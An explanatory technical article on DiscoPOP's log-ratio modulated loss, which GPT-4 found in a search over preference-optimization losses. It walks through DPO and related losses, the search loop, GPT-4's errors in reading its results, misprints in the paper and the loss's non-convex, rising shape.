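# DiscoPOP: the log-ratio modulated preference loss found by GPT-4

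## Preference losses before the search

DiscoPOP (Discovered Preference Optimization) is a loss function for training language models on pairs of answers, one marked better than the other. A loss function measures how badly a model fits its training data, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote DiscoPOP in 2024 during a search run by researchers at Sakana AI, Oxford and Cambridge. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a blend of two older losses, the logistic and the exponential.

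### Preference pairs and the two-stage method

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The probability of a long answer is tiny, so practitioners work with its logarithm, a negative number that can be in the hundreds. Preference training usually starts from a model already trained on good example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). People, or another language model, then compare two answers to the same prompt and mark one as preferred. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together form a preference pair.

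The older way of using such pairs has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y for a prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers one answer to another as σ(first answer's score − second answer's score), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Elo ratings in chess use the same principle. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used the Bradley-Terry model to fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour.

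In the second stage the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores. Developers hold it back with a KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers that the trained model generates, of log(π/π_ref), where π is the trained model's probability for the answer and π_ref that of the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT checkpoint. It is zero when the two models agree. Training then maximizes

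average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref)

with the constant β (beta) fixing how much reward a given drift must earn. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was fitted to, and without a restraint the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The method is heavy to run. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, count four models in it: the one in training, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that the reinforcement learning needs.

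### How DPO reduces two stages to one loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The derivation begins by asking which model would maximize the objective for a given reward function. The answer has a closed form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal model multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Lambert shows in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training that, apart from a term that does not depend on π, the objective equals −β times the KL divergence between π and this reweighted distribution. The KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the reweighted distribution maximizes the objective.

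Nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues get rid of it by solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is β times the log-ratio difference

ρ = log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]

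and the probability of the recorded preference becomes σ(βρ). Its negative logarithm is the DPO loss, also known as the logistic loss: log(1 + exp(−βρ)). The KL penalty no longer appears as a term of its own. It enters through the reference model inside ρ, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected answer −118. After some training, the model being trained gives them −114 and −122. The chosen answer has gained 6 and the rejected one has lost 4, so ρ = 6 − (−4) = 10. With β = 0.05, βρ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so ρ is 0 for every pair and the loss is log 2, or 0.693.

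The loss depends only on how much the chosen answer's log-probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. If training had instead taken the two log-probabilities to −130 and −138, ρ would still be −10 − (−20) = 10 and the loss would be the same, though both answers would have become less likely. Lambert warns of this, and it happens in practice. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B Gemma*, a DPO-trained model whose recipe Lu and colleagues reused, gives the average of β times the log-ratio on held-out pairs as −3.37 for chosen answers and −4.97 for rejected ones. The mean βρ was therefore 1.60, even though the chosen answers had on average become less likely. If β was 0.05, the value used in the later search, the mean ρ was about 32. About 72% of the pairs had ρ above 0. The rest were misranked, meaning the model had moved towards the rejected answer.

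The slope of the loss determines how strongly each pair affects the model during training. For the logistic loss, the slope in ρ is −β · σ(−βρ), where σ(−βρ) acts as the pair's weight. With β = 0.05, a pair at ρ = −10 gets a weight of 0.62 and a pair at ρ = 10 gets 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model because the weight falls off at a smaller ρ. For example, βρ reaches 1 at ρ = 20 when β is 0.05, and at ρ = 2 when β is 0.5.

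DPO is an offline method, since it trains on a fixed set of pairs. It is still a common starting point but no longer the strongest option. Zhang (2026) notes in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that iterative versions score higher on academic benchmarks. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

### Any function of βρ gives an algorithm

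Other losses appeared at about the same time. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used a hinge loss, which decreases linearly until the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a set margin, then stays at zero. It compared the two answers without a reference model, and a second term for imitating target answers kept the model near its starting point. Liu and colleagues added the reference model to the comparison, which made the hinge loss a function of ρ. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) used a squared loss. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), IPO was meant to avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption, and a small synthetic experiment suggested that it could avoid an overfitting problem in DPO.

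In February 2024, Tang, Guo and colleagues brought these methods under one formula in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. They observed that fitting a reward model is binary classification, where the difference in reward between two answers is the score used to predict which one the person chose. Statisticians had developed loss functions for that task over decades. Any such function f gives a training algorithm when βρ replaces the reward difference and f(βρ) is averaged over the preference pairs. Tang and colleagues also proved that the model at the global minimum of this average is the one the two-stage method would reach with a reward model fitted by the same f. Real training may not find that minimum.

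The table lists the four losses most relevant here. Each of the last three columns gives the value of f, followed by its slope with respect to βρ. The slope with respect to ρ is β times as large.

| Loss | f(βρ) | Method | βρ = −1 | βρ = 0 | βρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | DPO | 1.313; −0.731 | 0.693; −0.500 | 0.313; −0.269 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − βρ) | SLiC | 2; −1 | 1; −1 | 0; corner, from −1 to 0 |
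| Squared | (βρ − 1)² | IPO | 4; −4 | 1; −2 | 0; 0 |
| Exponential | exp(−βρ) | none in early 2024 | 2.718; −2.718 | 1; −1 | 0.368; −0.368 |

The exponential loss comes from AdaBoost, a 1995 classification algorithm, and Tang and colleagues knew of no preference method that used it. It is nearly the same as the logistic loss for well-ranked pairs, and the difference shrinks as βρ grows. For misranked pairs, the exponential loss is much steeper. Its slope is about 148 in size at βρ = −5, while the logistic slope never exceeds 1, so a single mislabelled pair can dominate an update.

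### Why the hand-made losses are convex

A classifier has to put each pair on the correct side of zero. The 0-1 loss measures this directly, with a value of 1 for a pair on the wrong side and 0 for a pair on the right side. It is flat except for one jump, so its slope can't guide training. It is usually replaced with a convex loss, a curve whose slope never decreases from left to right. Such a curve has no separate dips where a pair could get stuck above the lowest point.

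Tang and colleagues also require f to be decreasing at βρ = 0, which places its minimum, if it has one, on the side of the preferred answer. A classical theorem then guarantees that a predictor that minimizes the average loss agrees with the majority preference, even when annotators disagree about a pair. The guarantee applies only to a predictor that can take any value for any pair. Also, a loss that is convex in ρ is still not convex in the billions of weights that training changes.

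A convex loss can still rise as ρ grows, but the logistic, hinge and exponential losses never do, because of their particular formulas. The logistic loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability σ(βρ), which always increases with ρ. The hinge loss comes from support vector machines, classifiers that look for a wide margin between two classes, and it is zero for every pair beyond the margin. The exponential loss exp(−βρ) shrinks towards zero without reaching it. None of the three therefore pushes the model to reduce ρ on any pair. The squared loss does rise once βρ passes 1, because it is designed to bring every pair to the same lead over the reference model, ρ = 1/β. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows a drawback of this fixed target. With β = 0.05 the target is ρ = 20, so if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more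 than 20 in log-probability, a perfectly fitted pair still leaves the rejected answer more likely.

The catalogue of Tang and colleagues already included one non-convex loss, the Savage loss, 1/(1 + exp(βρ))². They treat it as convex, but it falls from 1 to 0 as ρ increases, and a convex function bounded on the whole real line must be constant. But it too never rises. DiscoPOP is unusual because its blend of logistic and exponential losses is non-convex and also rises over a range of ρ.

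### How much the choice of f seemed to matter

The tail of f, its behaviour at large βρ, determines how far training moves the model from the reference model. Tang and colleagues showed this with a toy problem that has three possible answers, where the data always rank the first above the second and the second above the third. With the logistic and exponential losses, the model learned to give the first answer every time, even at β = 1, because the slopes of these losses shrink but never reach zero. With the hinge and squared losses, it stayed closer to the reference model.

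In language models, the differences between losses largely disappeared. Tang and colleagues trained T5 models of under a billion parameters to summarize texts, using six losses and a range of β, and judged the summaries with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. For every loss, quality first rose and then fell as the model drifted from its starting point. Peak quality was similar across losses, but it occurred near β = 1 for the squared loss and near 10 for the logistic and exponential losses. The exponential loss came out slightly ahead, though Tang and colleagues thought the margin might be noise. A second comparison, in which the language model PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries, also found the losses roughly equal and suggested that choosing the right β mattered more than choosing the right f. These results come from one task and small models, and five of the six losses were convex.

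Researchers had designed every leading preference loss by hand, usually from a theoretical argument, and Lu and colleagues called the space of possible f "under-explored". In an automatic search, a program proposes a loss, trains a model with it, scores the model on some task, and uses the score to choose the next proposal. Earlier searches of this kind in machine learning had to fix the form of each candidate in advance, such as a small neural network or an expression in a purpose-built language. Lu and colleagues let GPT-4 write each candidate as ordinary Python code and did not require the loss to be convex.

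The experiments of Tang and colleagues point to a problem for any such search. If each loss has its own best β, comparing losses at a single β partly measures how well that value suits each one. Lu and colleagues held β at 0.05 throughout.

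## How GPT-4 searched for a loss in 2024

Each run of the search was one long conversation in which GPT-4 proposed losses and a Python script tried out each one and returned a test score. Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 losses this way, all at β = 0.05.

### The prompt and the loop

Lu and colleagues start the conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model. In it, they ask GPT-4 to act as a machine learning researcher who is testing loss functions, and to draw on the literature on binary classification. GPT-4 must reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with three fields: a "thought" with its reasoning, a "name" for the loss, and the "code" of a Python function. The prompt includes a sample reply with the DPO loss.

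For each preference pair, the function receives four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected answers under both the model in training and the reference model. GPT-4 can add its own constants but cannot change β. This allows more losses than the recipe of Tang and colleagues, where a loss depends only on βρ. The function can also use the four log-probabilities separately or combine information from several pairs, and GPT-4 did both several times.

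GPT-4's goal is to maximize a number called "fitness", which the prompt describes only as performance on a downstream task. The prompt does not name the test or indicate how much fitness would vary between two training runs with the same loss.

The first message after the system prompt contains the code and fitness of four known losses:

- logistic (DPO): 7.8875
- hinge (SLiC): 7.88125
- squared (IPO): 7.84
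- pairwise KTO: 7.603125

The squared loss appears here as (ρ − 1/(2β))², which pulls every pair towards ρ = 10, while the version that Tang and colleagues used pulls towards 20. The pairwise form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) compares each chosen answer's log-ratio with the average over the rejected answers in the same batch, and each rejected answer's log-ratio with the average over the chosen ones.

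Before training, the script runs a unit test to check that the code works and returns one loss value per pair. If the code fails, the script sends GPT-4 the error message with a request for another proposal. If it passes, the script trains a model, measures its fitness, and sends GPT-4 the fitness score with a request for the next loss. All earlier proposals, including the bad ones, stay in the conversation.

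Sakana AI describes the method as evolutionary, with GPT-4 mutating the code. Unlike an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, the loop has no fixed rule for discarding weak candidates, so GPT-4 alone decides which earlier idea to build on. Sakana AI tried Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 in the same role and found they could also write suitable losses. It chose GPT-4 to see what a frontier model of the time could do.

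### Training and grading one candidate

Each candidate loss was used to train the same SFT checkpoint, zephyr-7b-gemma-sft, which is Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model after supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 example conversations. The preference pairs came from Argilla DPO Mix 7K, whose makers filtered three larger datasets down to about 7,000 pairs with a highly rated chosen answer. With the DPO loss, this recipe reproduces Zephyr 7B Gemma, so the search changed only the loss function in an existing recipe.

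Training updated all the model's weights over two passes through the data, at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Each of the eight Nvidia A100 GPUs processed two pairs at a time and added up the gradients from eight such steps before each update. One update therefore used 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 pairs, and a full run had only about 110 updates. Lu and colleagues used the same settings for every loss.

The fitness was the trained model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions from fields such as writing, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up question. GPT-4 graded the answers from 0 to 10, so it both wrote the losses and judged the results. With two answers per question, the score is an average of 160 grades, so the gap of 0.00625 between the logistic and hinge losses is equivalent to one extra point on one answer.

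A training run took about 30 minutes and used about 4 GPU-hours. Training 100 candidates one after another would take about two days and roughly 400 GPU-hours. The fees for GPT-4's proposals and grades would be extra.

### The printed run

Lu and colleagues print one run in full. It has 18 proposals, and 14 of them passed the unit test and got a score.

| Proposal | Loss | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
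| 1 | Logistic, with a margin of 0.1 subtracted from ρ | 7.709 |
| 2 | Logistic, with a margin that varies from pair to pair | 7.519 |
| 3 | Logistic plus hinge | 7.738 |
| 4 | 2 × logistic plus 0.5 × hinge | 7.856 |
| 5 | Logistic and hinge, blended according to ρ | 7.669 |
| 6 | Square of the logistic loss | 7.601 |
| 7 | Logistic, with more weight on hard pairs | 7.841 |
| 8 | Logistic, with ρ divided by 2 | 7.869 |
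| 9 | Logistic with label smoothing | invalid |
| 10 | Label smoothing, second attempt | 6.425 |
| 11 | Logistic, weighted by position in the batch | 7.872 |
| 12 | Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic Loss (PADLL) | 7.941 |
| 13 | PADLL, with a margin of 0.2 subtracted from ρ | 7.613 |
| 14, 15 | Triplet loss, two versions | invalid |
| 16 | Separate margins for chosen and rejected answers | invalid |
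| 17 | Separate margins, corrected | 7.525 |
| 18 | Logistic, scaled by distance from the reference model | 7.331 |

PADLL was the only proposed loss that beat the logistic loss's score of 7.8875. Lu and colleagues plot the run as a line with six labelled losses, each scoring higher than the one before. The line leaves out the four starting losses, and its first five labelled points are below the logistic baseline.

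GPT-4 mostly recombined known ideas. It took margins from support vector machines, extra weight on hard examples from object detection, and label smoothing (training towards slightly less than full certainty) from image classification. PADLL came from reversing one of these ideas. Proposal 7 had given more weight to pairs that the model ranked wrongly, but in proposal 12 GPT-4 gave such pairs less weight, on the hypothesis that they might be outliers or labelling errors.

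Three of the four invalid functions returned one average for the whole batch instead of a value for each pair. GPT-4 fixed this bug after proposal 9 but made the same mistake in proposals 15 and 16. Proposal 14 failed with a different error, probably because its formula left out the trained model's log-probability for the rejected answer. GPT-4's suggested explanation was an empty intermediate result, and proposal 15 left out the same input again.

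### Where GPT-4 misread its results

After proposal 1 scored 7.709, GPT-4 wrote that the proposal had outperformed the hinge and squared losses, which had in fact scored higher, at 7.881 and 7.84. After proposal 3 scored 7.7375, GPT-4 wrote that it had "slightly outperformed" the logistic baseline, which had scored 7.8875. GPT-4 built proposal 4 on this mistaken comparison, and proposal 4 scored higher than proposal 3 but did not exceed the baseline.

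Proposal 11 scored 0.003 more than proposal 8, a difference of half a point on one of the 160 answers. GPT-4 took this as a sign that "emphasizing more recent samples can be beneficial". But the code gives slightly more weight to pairs that come later in a batch, and that order has nothing to do with age. With two pairs on each GPU, the relative weights are 0.47 and 0.53, so proposal 11 is nearly the logistic loss again. Even so, GPT-4's next proposal was PADLL, which it presented as a refinement of this one.

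GPT-4's explanations for low scores can also be wrong about its own code. Proposal 2 was supposed to penalize confident mistakes more heavily, and GPT-4 suggested that it scored low because the loss might have penalized too much. The loss subtracts a margin of |a| − |b| from ρ = a − b, where a is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one in the trained model, and b is the same difference in the reference model. When a and b are both positive, the margin cancels ρ. When only a is positive, a constant remains. The loss is therefore flat for every pair where the trained model already gives the chosen answer a higher probability, so those pairs have no effect on training.

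Proposal 18 has a more basic flaw: its loss starts at the lowest possible value, so the model has nothing to learn. The proposal multiplies a logistic loss by the average distance the two log-probabilities have moved from the reference model, and that distance is zero at the start of training. The proposal's score of 7.331 is probably close to what the SFT checkpoint would get without preference training.

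Proposal 10 scored even lower, at 6.425, probably because of a mistake in its code. GPT-4 meant to soften the logistic loss a little with label smoothing, but the code computes 45% of the logistic loss plus 55% of the same loss with the two answers swapped. This sum is lowest at a ρ of about −4, so training pushes every pair slightly towards the rejected answer. GPT-4 concluded that label smoothing might not suit preference training and dropped it, although the code had not really tested it.

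### How much one score can vary

Two proposals are so similar to another loss that their scores are accidental repeat measurements. Proposal 1 subtracts 0.1 from ρ. With β at 0.05, this shifts βρ by 0.005 and changes the weight of any pair by at most 0.5%. In practice it is the DPO loss, yet it scored 7.709 and DPO scored 7.8875.

Proposal 13 subtracts 0.2 from ρ in PADLL. This changes the slope by at most 1%, except for pairs with ρ between 0 and 0.2, which get about half the weight. Every pair starts at ρ = 0, but training soon moves most of them out of that range. The score fell from 7.941 to 7.613. GPT-4's suggested explanation was that the margin had penalized pairs near the boundary too heavily.

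These gaps are 0.18 and 0.33. PADLL beat the logistic loss by 0.05 and was the best of 14 scored attempts, so its lead could be due to luck. The printed run alone is not good evidence that PADLL is a better loss than DPO.

Proposal 8 shows another weakness of the comparison. GPT-4 divided ρ by 2 before multiplying it by β, which gives exactly the DPO loss at β = 0.025. The prompt had fixed β, but multiplying ρ by a constant inside the function can still change the effective β. A new loss could therefore score well because of its effective β rather than its new shape.

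### Testing the loop on image classification

Lu and colleagues first tried the loop on a problem that needed less compute: classifying images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. GPT-4 proposed losses for a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and each training run lasted five epochs. GPT-4 then received the classifier's accuracy on validation images as feedback.

The usual loss for this task is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. GPT-4 started with a label-smoothed version and tuned its temperature, a constant that divides the classifier's raw scores. It then tried a squared-error loss, which improved accuracy, and combined the two ideas for another large gain. The best three losses also beat cross-entropy in longer runs of 100 epochs, on ResNet-18 and two other network designs. These results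 are better evidence than a single high score in the setting where GPT-4 found the losses.

Lu and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 to test whether feedback matters. They ran the loop with and without giving GPT-4 the accuracy of each proposal. Without the scores, the results were worse and improved less often from one proposal to the next, so GPT-4 did use them, at least on this task.

They report no such comparison for preference losses, where it would have taken far more compute. The result may not hold for those losses, because the feedback GPT-4 received was a score that could differ by 0.2 or more between nearly identical losses. A fair control would have GPT-4 write 100 proposals without being given any scores, and then select the best few in the same way.

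Other changes to the loop made little difference on CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random GPT-4's output is, from 0.1 to 1.0. They also showed GPT-4 only the best earlier proposals, removed the "thought" field, and left out invalid code and its error messages. They averaged each version's results over three independent runs.

### The seven losses and the origin of LRML

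Lu and colleagues listed seven of the roughly 100 candidates. All seven scored higher on MT-Bench than the four starting losses. The table describes what GPT-4's code for each one does.

| Loss | Full name | What the code computes |
|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | Dynamic Blended Adaptive Quantile Loss | Logistic and exponential losses, blended according to how much ρ varies within the batch |
| AQL | Adaptive Quantile Loss | Logistic and hinge losses, with a larger share of hinge as ρ grows |
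| PADLL | Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic Loss | Logistic loss, with half the weight for misranked pairs |
| AQFL | Adaptive Quantile Feedback Loss | Logistic and hinge losses, with more logistic for pairs far from a threshold that depends on the batch |
| CELL | Combined Exponential + Logistic Loss | Logistic and exponential losses in equal parts |
| LRML | Log Ratio Modulated Loss | Logistic and exponential losses, blended according to each pair's ρ |
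| PFL | Policy Focused Loss | Half the logistic loss if the model finds the chosen answer more likely, otherwise twice the hinge loss |

Some of the losses are named after features that have little or no effect. In AQL, the "adaptive quantile" is a threshold that stays between 0.495 and 0.505, a negligible range when ρ is often in the tens. In DBAQL, the code calculates a similar quantile but never uses it. DBAQL's blending weight depends on the variance of ρ. Once that variance exceeds about 5, the logistic term gets more than 99% of the weight, and the loss is almost the same as DPO with β = 0.056.

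Only PADLL, CELL and LRML compute the loss for each pair from that pair's ρ alone, as in the recipe of Tang and colleagues. DBAQL, AQL and AQFL use averages or variances over the batch, so the loss for one pair depends on the other pairs in the batch. PFL checks which answer is more likely under the trained model, regardless of the answers' probabilities under the reference model.

Five of the seven, including LRML, use ρ somewhere in the code without first multiplying it by β, and PFL does not use β at all. This was harmless during the search because β never changed. Lu and colleagues later added the constant τ = 0.05 to the published formulas to keep the shape of these losses stable at other values of β.

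LRML does not appear in the printed run. Lu and colleagues also plot a second run, whose labelled improvements are a smoothed hinge loss, an "exponential log loss", CELL and AQL. Only proposals that set a new best score get a label. LRML scored slightly below CELL, so it may have come later in that run without a label, or from a different run. The README in their code repository has instructions for starting a new search but no log of the old ones. GPT-4's reasoning for LRML is therefore missing, apart from a code comment that the blend should depend on the size of the log-ratio.

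Proposal 5 in the printed run is close to LRML. It weights the logistic loss by σ(−ρ) and the hinge loss by σ(ρ). LRML uses the same two weights, with the exponential loss in place of the hinge. The hinge and exponential losses are nearly equal when βρ is close to 0, so the two blends differ mainly for well-ranked pairs, where the hinge part reaches zero at ρ = 20 and the exponential part continues to fall. GPT-4 abandoned proposal 5 after it scored 7.669, while LRML scored 7.916. Scores for near-identical losses in the same run differ enough that it is hard to say how much of this gap comes from the formula.

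Two of the other losses are useful for comparison with LRML. PADLL is

0.9 · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) for ρ ≥ 0
0.45 · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) for ρ < 0

The loss jumps from 0.312 just below ρ = 0 to 0.624 at ρ = 0, so a pair's loss doubles when the model starts to rank it correctly. The jump doesn't affect training, which uses only the slope. The slope is negative on both sides, so PADLL always pushes ρ up, at half strength for misranked pairs.

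CELL is

0.5 · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + 0.5 · exp(−βρ)

Both parts are convex and decrease as ρ grows, so CELL is also convex and decreasing. It treats misranked pairs in the opposite way to PADLL: at βρ = −5, its slope with respect to βρ is about −75, compared with −0.45 for PADLL. At ρ = 0, LRML also weights its two parts equally, so CELL and LRML both equal 0.847 there.

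## The loss itself: formula, slope and non-convex shape

CELL weights the two losses equally at every ρ, while LRML's weights change with ρ and are equal only at ρ = 0. As a result, the LRML loss increases with ρ near ρ = 0, where every pair starts.

### From GPT-4's code to the formula

The code first computes ρ from the four log-probabilities and then takes its sigmoid. This is the blending weight, the share of the exponential loss, and the logistic loss gets the rest:

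LRML(ρ) = (1 − σ(ρ)) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + σ(ρ) · exp(−βρ), with β = 0.05

At ρ = 10, as in the earlier example, the blending weight is 0.99995, so the loss is almost exactly exp(−0.5), or 0.607. The DPO loss for the same pair is 0.474.

The blending weight depends on ρ, while the two losses depend on βρ, which is twenty times smaller. The blend therefore switches from the logistic to the exponential loss over a narrow range of βρ. The exponential loss has 0.7% of the weight at ρ = −5 and 99.3% at ρ = 5, while βρ only moves from −0.25 to 0.25. Since ρ is often in the tens, LRML is in practice the logistic loss for most misranked pairs and the exponential loss for most well-ranked ones.

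Lu and colleagues publish the formula with the constant τ = 0.05 in the blending weight:

(1 − σ(βρ/τ)) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + σ(βρ/τ) · exp(−βρ)

At β = 0.05, βρ/τ equals ρ, so the published formula and the generated code are the same function. They differ at any other β, because only the published formula uses τ to keep the loss a fixed function of βρ. Sakana AI's model card for *DiscoPOP-zephyr-7b-gemma*, a model trained with LRML, gives the generated code without τ, so anyone who copies it and changes β gets a different loss from the published one.

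### Two misprints in the paper

Lu and colleagues print the formula in several places. Two of them contain a sign error, and both errors remain in the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

Equation 4 gives the logistic loss the weight σ(βρ/τ) − 1, which is negative. Equation 5 has the correct weight, 1 − σ(βρ/τ). Training with the negative weight would push every misranked pair further towards the rejected answer, because the loss would fall without limit as ρ falls.

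Equation 27, in the appendix, has an extra minus sign inside the exponential loss. The paper defines that loss as exp(−βρ), and the extra sign turns it into exp(βρ), which grows with ρ. The resulting function is lowest near ρ = −2, so training on it would move ρ toward that value for every pair. The generated code, printed in the same appendix and on Sakana AI's model card, has the right signs.

### Deriving the slope

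Both the shares and the losses change with ρ, so the slope needs the product rule. The derivative of σ(ρ) is σ(ρ)(1 − σ(ρ)), which gives

slope = σ(ρ)(1 − σ(ρ)) · [exp(−βρ) − log(1 + exp(−βρ))]
− β · (1 − σ(ρ)) · σ(−βρ)
− β · σ(ρ) · exp(−βρ)

The last two lines are the slopes of the logistic and exponential losses, each multiplied by its share, and both are negative at every ρ. The top line comes from the change in the shares and is always positive. As ρ grows, the logistic loss's share falls and the exponential loss's share rises, and the exponential loss is always larger because z is greater than log(1 + z) for every positive z.

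At ρ = 0, the change in the shares contributes 0.25 × 0.307 = 0.0767 to the slope, the logistic part contributes −0.0125, and the exponential part contributes −0.025, for a total of +0.0392. At the same point, the slope of DPO is −0.025 and that of CELL, whose shares never change, is −0.0375.

| ρ | Exponential share | LRML loss | LRML slope | DPO loss | DPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.0% | 1.313 | −0.0366 | 1.313 | −0.0366 |
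| −10 | 0.0% | 0.974 | −0.0311 | 0.974 | −0.0311 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.829 | −0.0253 | 0.826 | −0.0281 |
| −2.37 | 8.5% | 0.786 | 0 | 0.754 | −0.0265 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.847 | +0.0392 | 0.693 | −0.0250 |
| 1.44 | 80.8% | 0.878 | 0 | 0.658 | −0.0241 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.777 | −0.0375 | 0.576 | −0.0219 |
| 10 | 100.0% | 0.607 | −0.0303 | 0.474 | −0.0189 |
| 20 | 100.0% | 0.368 | −0.0184 | 0.313 | −0.0134 |

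### The rising interval and its cause

The loss has a local minimum of 0.786 at ρ = −2.37 and a local maximum of 0.878 at ρ = 1.44. Between these points it rises with ρ, most steeply near ρ = −0.3, where the slope is 0.041. After the maximum the loss falls towards zero, but it stays above 0.786 until ρ is about 4.8.

Lu and colleagues report the same two turning points but label them as values of βρ, when the figures are correct only as values of ρ. With β = 0.05, a βρ of −2.37 would mean a ρ of −47, where the loss is 2.46 instead of the 0.786 at the turning point. The turning points in βρ are −0.119 and 0.072.

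The rise comes from the gap between the two losses that LRML blends. At ρ = 0, the logistic loss is 0.693 and the exponential loss is 1. Both fall only a little over the few units of ρ in which LRML switches from logistic to exponential, so the blended loss rises.

Either of two small changes to the code would remove the rise. The first is to divide the logistic loss by log 2, which makes it equal to 1 at ρ = 0, the same as the exponential loss. The blend then falls at every ρ. The second is to treat the blending weight as a constant during each update, which takes one extra call in PyTorch, the library GPT-4 wrote for. The top line of the slope formula then disappears, leaving only the two negative lines.

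GPT-4 may not have intended the rise, but without its reasoning for LRML there is no way to check.

### The first update lowers ρ

Every pair starts at ρ = 0, where the slope is +0.0392. Reducing the loss there means lowering ρ, which moves the model towards the rejected answers.

The first LRML update is the reverse of the first DPO update. The gradient for a batch is the average over its pairs of the slope multiplied by the gradient of ρ. When every pair has the same slope, that slope is a common factor, equal to +0.0392 for LRML and −0.025 for DPO. For the same batch, the LRML gradient is therefore 1.57 times as long as the DPO gradient and points in the opposite direction. Sakana AI trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, which nearly cancels the difference in length but not the difference in direction.

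Lu and colleagues call it surprising that the loss has "negative gradients" at ρ = 0, but the slope there is positive. They may have meant the direction of the update, which is the negative of the slope and lowers ρ. A negative slope would not be surprising, since DPO has one too. The turning points they report also imply that the loss rises at ρ = 0, which lies between the minimum and the maximum. Their plot of the slopes implies the same, because its axis extends as far above zero as below it, and the slopes of DPO and the hinge loss never go above zero.

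### Why a rising loss is stranger than a non-convex one

Non-convexity alone is not very unusual. The Savage loss in Tang and colleagues' catalogue is non-convex, and so is PADLL, because it jumps at ρ = 0. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* allows a different part of the method, the function that measures drift from the reference model, to be non-convex.

A non-convex loss can still fall everywhere, in which case its shape affects only how hard training pushes each pair towards the chosen answer. Where a loss rises, training pushes the pair towards the rejected answer. The LRML loss rises between ρ = −2.37 and ρ = 1.44. Its non-convex stretch, where the slope decreases from left to right, runs from about ρ = −0.3 to ρ = 4.8. The loss is therefore locally convex for the first part of its rise, up to about −0.3, and falls over the part of the non-convex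 stretch beyond 1.44.

IPO's squared loss also rises, but only once the model favours the chosen answer by more than the target amount. LRML rises at the starting point, before the model has learned anything from the pair, and falls again once the pair is well ranked. A fixed target for ρ would not explain this shape.

The rise also means that the theorem supporting the hand-made losses does not cover LRML. Tang and colleagues require a loss that is convex and decreasing at ρ = 0, and LRML is neither. A direct calculation shows that the theorem's conclusion holds anyway. If 60% of annotators prefer the first of two answers and 40% the second, the average DPO loss is lowest when the model has moved towards the first answer by ρ = 8.1. The average LRML loss is lowest at ρ = 15.6, also on the majority's side.

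The two losses differ more when the annotators are evenly split. The DPO loss is then lowest at ρ = 0, so the model stays where it began. LRML has two equally low points, at ρ = 9.6 and −9.6, where the average loss is 0.790, compared with 0.847 at ρ = 0. A model that minimized LRML would favour one of the two answers even though no majority preferred it.

The lowest point is therefore in a reasonable place unless the annotators are tied. Reaching it from ρ = 0 is difficult because the dip at ρ = −2.37 is closer.

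### How training can still succeed

If every pair always had the same ρ, small steps of gradient descent would move that ρ to −2.37, and it would stay there. In practice, training with LRML at β = 0.05 produces models that rank well against DPO-trained ones, so most pairs must somehow get past the rise. Lu and colleagues did not study how this happens, so the explanation below is an inference from the formula and the training settings.

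The pairs' ρ values soon spread out, because the answers differ in length and content and each update therefore changes ρ by a different amount for each pair. An update that lowers the average ρ in one batch can raise ρ for some pairs in other batches. LRML pushes ρ up for pairs above 1.44, weakly at first but harder than DPO would from about ρ = 2.4. It also pushes ρ up for pairs below −2.37, until they reach the dip at that value. Between these two turning points, it pushes ρ down.

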